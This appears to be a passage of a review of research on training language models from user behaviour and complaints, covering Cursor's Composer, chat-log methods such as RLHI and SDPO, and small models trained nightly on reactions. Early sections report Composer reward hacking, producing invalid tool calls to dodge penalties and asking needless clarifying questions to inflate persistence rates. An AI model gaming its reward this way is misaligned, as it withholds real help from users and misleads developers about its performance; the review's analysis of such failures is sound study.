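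Cursor reports Composer's gains on similar measures. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If 80% of edits had persisted before, 81.8% would persist now, or about 18 more per 1,000. If 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied, there would now be about three fewer dissatisfied ones per 1,000.

Cursor published these figures about its own product without starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The gains may well be real, since Cursor has enough traffic to easily detect changes this small, but some of the drop in complaints could come from faster answers instead of better code. Later releases don't show how much the live feedback contributes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits more training, harder tasks, more complex training environments and new learning methods,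 any of which could explain an improvement.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Live training also taught Composer to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. At first, Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Training may have made ordinary failed attempts less likely while leaving invalid calls alone, so the share of invalid calls grew. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

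In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. This problem was harder to spot because clarifying questions are often useful, and Cursor wants Composer to ask them when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though it does not explain how.

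This kind of hack can inflate the share of edits that persist. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 95% of edits persist on the 60 easy tasks and 60% persist on the 40 hard ones. If Composer makes an edit on every task, 81 of 100 edits persist. If it asks a question instead of making an edit on half of the hard tasks, 69 of 80 persist. The rate rises from 81% to 86%, but users get 12 fewer edits worth keeping. The persistence rate therefore needs to be read together with the number of edits.

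Tab also received a reward of zero when it showed nothing, as Cursor intended. But a programmer who sees no autocomplete suggestion just keeps typing, whereas someone who has asked an agent for a change is still waiting for it. Meta's training on hearts, which produced the needless goodbyes, made questions rarer instead.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users who need working code will object. Those objections help only if they affect the reward. Users whose requests ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed, but Cursor had been discarding such examples. The company discovered the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring.

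### What keeping an edit shows

Behaviour has advantages over ratings. It is plentiful, and people don't keep code out of politeness. Programmers can also run the code and see it fail, so they can base their reaction on whether it works, unlike users who never see the outcome of an answer. If a programmer tests an edit, builds on it and still has it a week later, that is better evidence of its quality than a thumbs-up given straight after reading it.

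Acceptance alone is a much weaker signal, because it often comes before any test. De Moor and colleagues cite research finding that developers frequently accept a suggestion and check it later, and that the accept rate correlates strongly with how productive developers feel. But in another study they mention, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% more productive when it had made them about 20% less productive. Training for acceptance could therefore produce a model that feels more helpful than it is.

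Waiting to see whether an edit persists filters out some of these mistakes, but a flawed edit still counts as a success if the programmer keeps it because fixing it is less work than starting again. If they rewrite one line out of twenty, 95% of the edit persists, even if that line was the one that mattered. A security hole that nobody notices persists too. People also delete good code when their plans change, so the measure counts some good edits as failures.

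Composer also usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while problems with maintaining code can take months to appear. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a finding that project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes written with Claude Code, but notes that this rate does not show whether quality declines as such changes accumulate.

Acceptance also depends on who is reviewing the code. Cursor reports that junior developers are more likely to accept code from Tab and senior developers more likely to accept code from agents. Each additional standard deviation of experience is associated with a roughly 6% higher rate of accepting agents' edits. If the reward pools everyone's reactions, it will reflect the standards of whoever uses each tool most.

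One sensible response is to keep programmers' behaviour out of the reward and use it only to check the results. The Copilot team took its reward from a language model that graded each suggestion, then looked at what programmers did in A/B tests. The grader will make mistakes, but training cannot directly exploit how the team counts accepted or retained code. Cursor's approach can pick up preferences that a grader would miss, but it optimises something very close to what Cursor later reports as success.

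Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. It would also be harder to use, because one judgment might cover hundreds of edits and Cursor would have to work out which ones led to it.

None of Cursor's results measure output diversity. Rewarding edits that are likely to be accepted should favour the most predictable ones. Programmers often want this from autocomplete, but it could also make unusual solutions rarer. The company is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would make its answers differ more between workplaces. Such a version could learn an organisation's bad habits just as easily as its useful conventions, because programmers used to an outdated or insecure method will tend to keep edits that follow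 it.

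## Chat logs: training on what users write next

Chatbot users often say what an answer lacked, because that is the quickest way to get a better one. Researchers can study these messages in public collections of chat logs. For example, WildChat holds more than a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their logs.

### Complaints, praise and new requests

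Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In 26.5%, users retried the same task with some feedback, and in 4.8% they repeated it without adding anything. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, users retried the same task with feedback in 83% of messages.

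The 26.5% is a generous count of complaints. It includes a user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay and wrote "i said 2000 + word", but also one who asked what wearing a hood meant in a particular world and then how its social classes saw the practice. The second user may have found the first answer incomplete, or may just have become curious. Stricter counts are much lower. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset whose makers searched about a million ChatGPT conversations and found feedback in fewer than 4%.

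Most research on these logs uses the classification in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), which has four types of negative feedback and one of praise. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare models, and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total.

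| Type of feedback | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Users rarely praise an answer because praise gets them nothing, while a correction may get them a better one. Satisfied users often leave without replying, and in the logs they look the same as users who gave up.

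Models are not very good at finding feedback in these logs. In the 2024 study, the open model Mixtral flagged 134 messages, but only 58 of them were among the 101 the researcher had found. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini, but in complete conversations it still found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Current models probably do better, but most of the datasets in use were built with older models, so they likely contain many mislabelled messages.

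### Why praise makes a poor target

The simplest way to use these messages is to train on the answers that users praised. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on 8,448 such answers. A human annotator preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the original versions had not been trained for conversation, so training on almost any reasonable chat answers might have helped.

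Liu and colleagues ran a harder test with Vicuna-7B, which was already a chatbot. They trained it to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, without using the content of the criticism. Vicuna's score on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions, stayed at 6.09 after training on LMSYS conversations and rose to 6.15 after training on WildChat. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS and 24.3 with WildChat.

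Praise may also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts to get round a model's safety training, in which users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Complaints were rarely about refusals, which made up less than 3% of praised answers, of criticised answers and of answers that received neither response.

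### RLHI: rewriting the criticised answer

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to use the content of users' complaints. They tested their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RLHI has two versions.

In the first version, a language model builds a user profile by reading someone's past messages and listing up to five preferences about answers, such as a liking for statistics. When the user criticises an answer, the model rewrites it using the complaint. It is prompted not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user wants otherwise. The rewrite and the original form a pair for direct preference optimisation, with the rewrite as the preferred answer. The training prompt includes the profile so that the model learns to connect a user's preferences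 with the kind of answer they wanted.

The second version handles requests that drew no complaint. The model generates 64 answers to one request, and a reward model scores them, with the user's profile as an additional input. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The user's reaction affects training here only through the profile.

The original answers came from OpenAI's models, and the researchers did not want to train Llama on them. They kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to go between them. So a user who complained about length was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, and Llama's replacement may not have had the same fault.

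For testing, the researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's profile and judged, from that user's point of view, whether the new answer was better than ChatGPT's original. The researchers also used two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to requests not tied to a particular user.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) | Arena-Hard |
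|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites made with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without the profile | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with the profile | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Most of these gains did not depend on anything the users had said about the answers. Training on rewrites made with the user's complaint raised the win rate by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 points for rewrites made without it. On the two standard benchmarks, the complaint added about one point or less. Likewise, the 77.9% on AlpacaEval, a high score for a small model, was close to the 77.0% produced with a reward model that had no information about the user.

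The complaints and profiles did help more when the answer was for a known person. When the prompt also included the profile at test time, the model trained on complaint-based rewrites won 54.9% of comparisons, and the one trained on rewrites from scratch won 47.3%. This is encouraging, but o3 judged the answers using a profile drawn from the same user's history. That gave a model trained to follow profiles an advantage whether or not the real user would have liked the answer. Ten human participants also preferred the RLHI models to the untrained Llama in 73% to 74% of comparisons. The researchers do not report a human comparison with the models trained without complaints or profiles, so the human results do not isolate the effect of user feedback.

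The researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that seemed to result from an unclear request. This filtering raised the gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the user test and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on the standard benchmarks. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten.

One reason may be that users differ so much. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred full answers and 36% concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers that a beginner could follow. A model trained on everyone's complaints without profiles could not satisfy both groups. Profiles avoid that problem for length and difficulty, but a profile that recorded a user's opinions could lead the model to agree with them. Jin and colleagues did not measure whether training made the model's answers to the same request more alike.

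The paper also reports better reasoning in an experiment with simulated users, where average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers took 10,000 flawed solutions to maths problems from a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user commented on each solution, for example "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model revised it. The comment always located the first mistake correctly, which someone asking for help with maths usually can't do, although it didn't give the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of expert annotation than of ordinary users' complaints. It also lacks a comparison with solutions revised without the comment.

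### SDPO: comparing probabilities with and without the complaint

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which needs neither a rewritten answer nor a reward model. It relies on a model's ability, in many cases, to identify what was wrong with an answer when given the user's reply.

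Suppose the model has written an answer and the user has replied. The researchers put the original request back into the model, this time with the user's reply attached as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. They don't ask for a new answer. Instead, they go through the old one token by token and calculate how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had known what the user would say. Each token then gets a score:

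score = log [ p(token | conversation, user's next message, earlier tokens) / p(token | conversation, earlier tokens) ]

The score is positive if knowing the user's reply makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Training then raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers it for those with negative scores. The model's input during training leaves out the user's reply, so the model learns to write from the start what it would otherwise have written only after a complaint.

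In the paper's example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model writes "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities that follow are invented for illustration. Showing the model the complaint might raise the probability of "YES" from 0.90 to 0.95, which gives a score of log(0.95/0.90), or about +0.05. The probability of the comma after it might fall from 0.60 to 0.03, because the complaint makes the answer likely to end there. The comma's score is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0. Training therefore leaves the probability of "YES" almost unchanged and makes the comma much less likely, so the model is more likely to stop after one word.

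SDPO penalizes the part of the answer that the user objected to, as long as the model interprets the objection correctly. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the model uses Bayes' rule to treat the user's reply as evidence about which answer came before it. Taken literally, this would wrongly make the long answer in the example more likely, because "I said YES or NO only" is a natural reply to a long answer and a very strange reply to a plain "YES". SDPO avoids this because its prompt presents the reply as guidance about what to write, but that departs from the assumption, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

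The researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. These conversations all came from WildFeedback, a selection in which users showed signs of dissatisfaction or asked for revisions. In a separate run, they trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of conversations chosen at random from WildChat.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
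|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

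Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark when it trained on the selected conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B made the largest single gain, on AlpacaEval, but got worse on the hard maths and coding prompts. Neither of the two versions of Olmo3-7B gained as much as two points on any benchmark. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the model is good enough to understand the user's complaint. The results for the two Qwen models fit this explanation, but the paper gives no margins of error, and a change of about one point could be chance.

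Qwen3-4B's results are also consistent with the model having learned mostly about style. Many complaints in chat logs are about length, format or tone, and presentation strongly affects AlpacaEval scores, which come from an LLM judge. The slight IFEval gains in all four models are harder to explain this way, because IFEval tests whether models follow exact instructions.

Copying the logged answers can't explain the gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9. Many of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker than Qwen, so the useful information must have come from how Qwen interpreted the users' replies.

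SDPO seems fairly robust to user replies that are unrelated to the answer. In one example, the user asks for an email to a teammate and then for the product of two numbers. Including the second request in the context hardly changes the probability of anything in the email, so the scores are close to zero. The researchers chose their examples as illustrations, but the small changes after training on random conversations also suggest that irrelevant replies do little harm.

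Replies that are relevant but wrong are more worrying. If someone insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that tends to agree with users will assign "Canberra" a lower probability once the objection is in its context, and SDPO will then train it to write "Canberra" less often for everyone. The method has no separate check on whether the user is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to push the model towards unsafe behaviour. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, barely changed with training (36.6% before, 36.5% after). That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen if a group of users shared a false belief and kept correcting the model.

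The researchers also used SDPO to adapt a model to one person, with another language model playing the user. One simulated user, who preferred concise, casual answers for beginners, replied to summaries written by Qwen3-4B. After training on 50 replies, the model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model soon adapted. The judge was told to consider only style and complexity and to ignore factual errors, so the win rates show how quickly the model learned a style but don't measure whether its summaries remained accurate.

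### The dispute over what complaints are worth

Liu and colleagues had already tested whether the content of complaints improves training, with discouraging results. For each criticised answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote one replacement using the complaint and another from scratch. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on one kind of replacement or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time.

Using the complaint in WildChat conversations raised Vicuna's MTBench score from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. LMSYS conversations gave smaller differences in the same directions, except that Mistral's MTBench score did not change.

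Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already detailed and clear, so a model trained to infer unstated preferences may stop following such requests closely. This seems right, because training on the vegan pasta recipe, for example, would teach a model to add requirements the user hasn't mentioned. Such additions may improve the answer to a short, vague question but are more likely to spoil the answer to a long, precise one.

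In their 2026 reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' complaints are useful but that the usual way of measuring quality hides this. In their rewriting experiment on real conversations, showing the model the complaint raised the share of problems it fixed by 19 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 27 for Qwen3-8B. Yet an LLM judge that had not been shown the complaint picked the rewrites made without it more often, by 55% to 32% for Gemini and 52% to 35% for Qwen, with the rest tied.

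The first of these results shows that models can do what a complaint asks, which is useful but not very surprising. Another model judged each rewrite by reading the complaint and checking whether the rewrite dealt with it, so a rewriter that had seen the complaint had an obvious advantage. The result doesn't show that the new answer is better overall, although the checker was also told to look for new errors.

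The checker also agreed only weakly with a human on real complaints (the kappa of 0.24). This weakens the evidence against the LLM judge too, because the same checker determined which answers were fixed. The judge may have been right in some of the cases where it seemed to prefer an unfixed answer.

The stronger evidence comes from the planted errors, where the checker and the human agreed well. Some of these errors were serious. One removed the condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts from a database, so the command would have deleted every account. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error only when it was given the complaint. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the corrected answer in 55% of these cases and the answer that still contained the error in 39%. With Qwen's rewrites, it chose the corrected answer 81% of the time.

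The difference probably arises because the judge misses the same errors as the model it is judging. Qwen missed many errors that a much stronger judge could easily see, but the errors that Gemini 3 Flash missed were also hard for the judge, its close relative. When the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to judge Qwen's rewrites, it was right 88% of the time about errors that it could fix unaided and 72% of the time about errors that it could fix only with help. A judge that overlooks an error has to choose on other grounds, and rewrites made without the complaint contained more changes to tone and formatting, which the judge seemed to favor.

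This weakness matters beyond the dispute because developers often use models to check what other models have learned from users. RLHI's filter discards a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original. If that reward model has the same weakness, the filter will discard some of the corrections that the model being trained most needs, because it could not have found them itself. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test RLHI's reward model, and the filter clearly removed a lot of bad data too.

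The model that planted each error also wrote the complaint about it, so the complaints were always correct. Even telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Real users are sometimes mistaken, and a model that responds this readily to a bare "Wrong" may also change correct answers.

The reply does not overturn Liu and colleagues' main finding, because it tested rewriting rather than training, and its authors only expect the result to carry over. Also, GPT-4 graded both MTBench and WildBench with the same instructions, so a judge's failure to take corrections into account can't easily explain why complaints helped on the first and hurt on the second.

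The two studies also used different complaints. Before testing the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of complaints that a model had classified as applying to everyone. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints of every kind. The selected half could well be valuable even if the whole set makes a shared model worse. On the present evidence, this is the most plausible way to reconcile the results, but nobody in this dispute has compared a model trained on the selected half with one trained on the whole set.

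Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, build this selection into training with a method called SLIFT. A model first splits each message into separate points, because one message can contain a correction, a preference and a new request. It then compares each point with the original task. A "Fix" is a point that every fully satisfactory answer would have to meet, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is a point that only some satisfactory answers would meet, such as a request for a kitchen analogy. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null" and has no positive effect on training.

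A version of SDPO trains the model's default behaviour on the fixes alone, not the whole message. Specs train a second component, which reads the request and the finished answer and either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a refinement. Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks, one of which uses simulated feedback.

Classifying complaints as Fixes or Specs is clearer than asking whether a complaint applies to everyone, and it would keep the vegan recipe from becoming the default. But the second component receives only the request and the answer, so it cannot account for a person being vegan unless they mention it. That preference should still be stored in a profile. The method also depends on the model classifying complaints correctly, and that model is the one that wrote the unsatisfactory answers or one much like it.

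### Helping people say what is wrong

All of these methods would work better if users gave better feedback about mistakes. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Many sent the same request again or gave vague instructions such as "Improve the flow". Some knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words. Others gave up after two or three failed corrections, started a new chat or finished the work themselves. Several of the less experienced users hadn't realised they could give feedback.

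The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that uses GPT-4o and makes criticism easier to express. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it. If they can't explain what bothers them, they can open a panel and answer short questions from the model until the complaint is specific. The interface also suggests improvements to a message before the user sends it, offers shortcuts for common instructions, and shows different versions of an answer side by side.

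Twenty people, mostly from technology companies and universities, each completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks, such as writing a fellowship application, drew on personal experience, so the model could not do them well without information from the user.

| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
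| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in clear wording, and people still wrote things like "Need one more version". The increase in length may overstate how much more people wrote, because the system added the highlighted passages to their messages. Still, changing the interface without changing the model led to a large rise in specific feedback.

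It took more effort, however. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and one said that working with comments brought a higher "cognitive load" but also more control. Participants found it easier to give feedback in FeedbackGPT, but they did not rate its output as significantly better (3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for ChatGPT) or feel significantly more productive (3.65, compared with 3.63). Someone doing an ordinary task would have less reason than these volunteers in an hour-long study to write more than twice as much for a result that seemed about the same, even if a developer could later use the comments to improve the model for others.

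## A small model trained each night on its user's reactions

The experiments on chat logs trained a model once and then tested it. In a product that keeps learning from its users, each round of training starts from a model that earlier feedback has already changed. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed this process for up to a year. A small model worked on tasks by day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. When it trained on attempts that had actually succeeded, it quickly got better at a simulated shopping task and stayed better. When the attempts were selected using the model's own judgments or users' reactions, the gains were usually smaller or didn't last.

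### Days of practice and nights of training

Kongsilp used versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts became "lessons" for that night's training, which also repeated lessons from recent days. The 127 runs lasted from 14 days to a year, and most conditions had three to five runs.

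Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built to test agents. The model reads a request, searches the shop and buys a product, and it fails if it has bought nothing after 15 steps. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 requests kept out of training and scored how well its purchases matched them from 0 to 100.

Before training, the model bought something on 19% of the test requests. After 14 days of training on true successes, it bought something on 99%. The average purchase scored 67 before training and 63 after, so the model had not become better at choosing products. Almost all of the rise in its overall score, from 13 to about 62, came from learning to finish the purchase. When a run "collapsed", the model had mostly stopped buying things.

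The runs differed mainly in the judge:

| Judge | What it based its decision on |
|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user had chosen, read without error |
| Model's own opinion | The request, the model's steps and what it bought |
| Model's own opinion with feedback | The same, plus the user's words |
| Separate reader | The request, the user's words and what the user did next, but not the purchase |

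The separate reader was another 0.6B model, and Kongsilp kept its weights fixed so that nightly training could not change its standards. It could mark an attempt as accepted or rejected, or mark the reaction as unclear, in which case the model being trained learned nothing from it.

### Self-judging improved, then decayed

At first, the model learned almost as fast from its own judgments as from the true outcome. After one week, the self-judged runs averaged 55 and the true-outcome runs 62. After two weeks, the self-judged runs had fallen to 27, while the true-outcome runs were at 63. Adding the user's words didn't help, as those runs fell from 45 to 23 during the second week. Runs without training scored 14.

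Five runs in which the model judged itself with the user's words continued for a year without recovering. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14, and ended at 5. The one true-outcome run that lasted a year ended at 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, and scores fell with all four.

One likely cause is that the model accepted its own mistakes. In the 14-day runs, failures made up 17% to 47% of the lessons that self-judging models chose. But self-judged runs with more failures did not reliably end lower, so something else probably contributed. The comparison with the true-outcome runs is also imperfect, because every other judge gave the model a second try after a rejected attempt, and successful retries added lessons and preference pairs that the true-outcome runs never had.

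Other researchers have found a similar rise and fall in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied models rewarded for being confident or for agreeing with their own most common answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a maths problem in 60 of 100 attempts, rewarding the majority answer pushes that share towards 100. The same training helps on problems where the majority answer is right. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model's starting abilities than on the training settings. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem and so loses all diversity in its output. He and colleagues got steadier gains, however, when the model checked its answers on tasks where checking is easier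 than solving.

### Polite reactions to failure

The first version of the separate reader learned from about 45,000 reactions, mostly from chat logs. It worked fairly well with a simulated shopper who responded plainly to each result. Four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, even though no run had learned from more than seven attempts.

Kongsilp then made the shopper more realistic. When the model bought nothing, the shopper gave up about half the time, with a parting message written by Gemini 3 Flash. Kongsilp also gave the reader more varied training, using labels from the larger Qwen3-32B. Two of the five runs with this version reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from one to three failed attempts that ended in a polite goodbye. In one, the shopper wanted loafers, got nothing,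 and wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this reaction its top score.

A small error rate was enough because the model failed so often at the start. If 24 of the first day's 30 attempts end without a purchase, the shopper gives up in about 12 of those 24. On recorded reactions, the reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval. At that rate, it would count about two of the 12 as successes on the first night. A run learned from at most six attempts that night, so those two failures could be a large part of its training.

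The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm and reluctant acceptance don't count. This cut the error rate from 15.8% to 1.0%, or about one false lesson in every eight first nights. On day 14, four of its five runs were between 53 and 60, close to the true-outcome runs at 63. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to 0. The stricter version also missed more real approval, counting 59% of plain acceptances such as "ok, thanks", compared with 70% for the previous version.

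Real customers can also be polite when support fails them. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, analysed support conversations from a fundraising platform, including 3,911 that customers rated. One customer wrote civil messages about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the conversation 1 out of 5. A language model classed the customer's tone as negative in only 30% of conversations rated 3 or lower. But simulated users may exaggerate the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with 451 people on the same tasks. They found polite language in 49.0% of messages when GPT-4o played the customer, compared with 15.3% of people's messages.

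### How closely failed lessons tracked the final score

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons strongly tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a run with a larger share of failures always had a lower final score.

This correlation overstates the effect of the failures. It includes the true-outcome runs, which had no failed lessons and scored 60 to 63, and it weakens to −0.61 without them. The relationship is also partly circular, because once a model stops buying, any later lessons can only be failures.

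The first night gives better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used one of the separate readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one learned nothing and ended at 6, and the other 12 ended at 28 or higher.

### Why clean lessons also faded

Keeping failures out of the lessons was not enough over a longer period. Kongsilp extended the runs with the stricter reader to 60 days. The four that had done well scored between 36 and 44 on day 30 but only between 9 and 22 on day 60, about the level of self-judging, even though just 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. The true-outcome runs were still at 62.

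The most obvious difference was the number of lessons. The stricter reader accepted about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was used to select them, and the model learned from only 10% to 13% of its good attempts. Kongsilp doubts that the shortage of lessons alone explains the decline, because runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and still had their gains on day 14. This is weak evidence, since the runs with the stricter reader were also doing well on day 14 and declined only later.

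Having few lessons could do harm because the nightly training repeats the 150 most recent examples, or about 45 shopping attempts. An attempt stays in that set for about two days at 20 lessons a day, but for about three weeks at two a day, and the model could then fit a few old purchases too closely. Kongsilp did not test this, and suggests limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day to find out whether the scarcity of lessons is the cause.

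### Customers who cannot see the outcome

The simulated shopper always knew what the model had bought, but in Kongsilp's last experiment the customer often couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. The experiment used Barres and Dong's customer-service benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), in which the agent changes flight bookings or orders in a database and the customer sees only the conversation. In one case a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was everything they needed.

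The stricter reader interpreted such thanks correctly, because the customers really were satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Before training, the 1.7B model had succeeded on 25% of airline test tasks and 11% of retail ones, so the accepted conversations were about as good as ones picked at random. After 30 days, the model's success rate across all test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, and with only three runs of each kind, the difference could be chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the runs trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on reactions ended at 2%.

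Using a more capable agent does not give the customer the missing information. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested 25 configurations of much larger models on the same benchmark and had three people rate a sample of the conversations. Of the conversations rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as in the whole sample (57.3%). An LLM judge that could also see the agent's actions and the customer's goal did much better, as only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, against 40.2% overall.

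Showing users the result also helps them notice failures. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to do tasks on websites. The users at first believed the agent had finished the task in 56% of 800 failed attempts, but this fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. In some of the attempts counted as failures, the agent had rightly stopped because the user wanted to check first.

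### Correct lessons from too few kinds of task

In the true-outcome runs on the customer-service benchmark, all the lessons were correct. About three quarters of them came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often, even though there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practise on. The 1.7B model's score rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks. On telecom tasks, which it never practised, its score fell from 32% to 10%.

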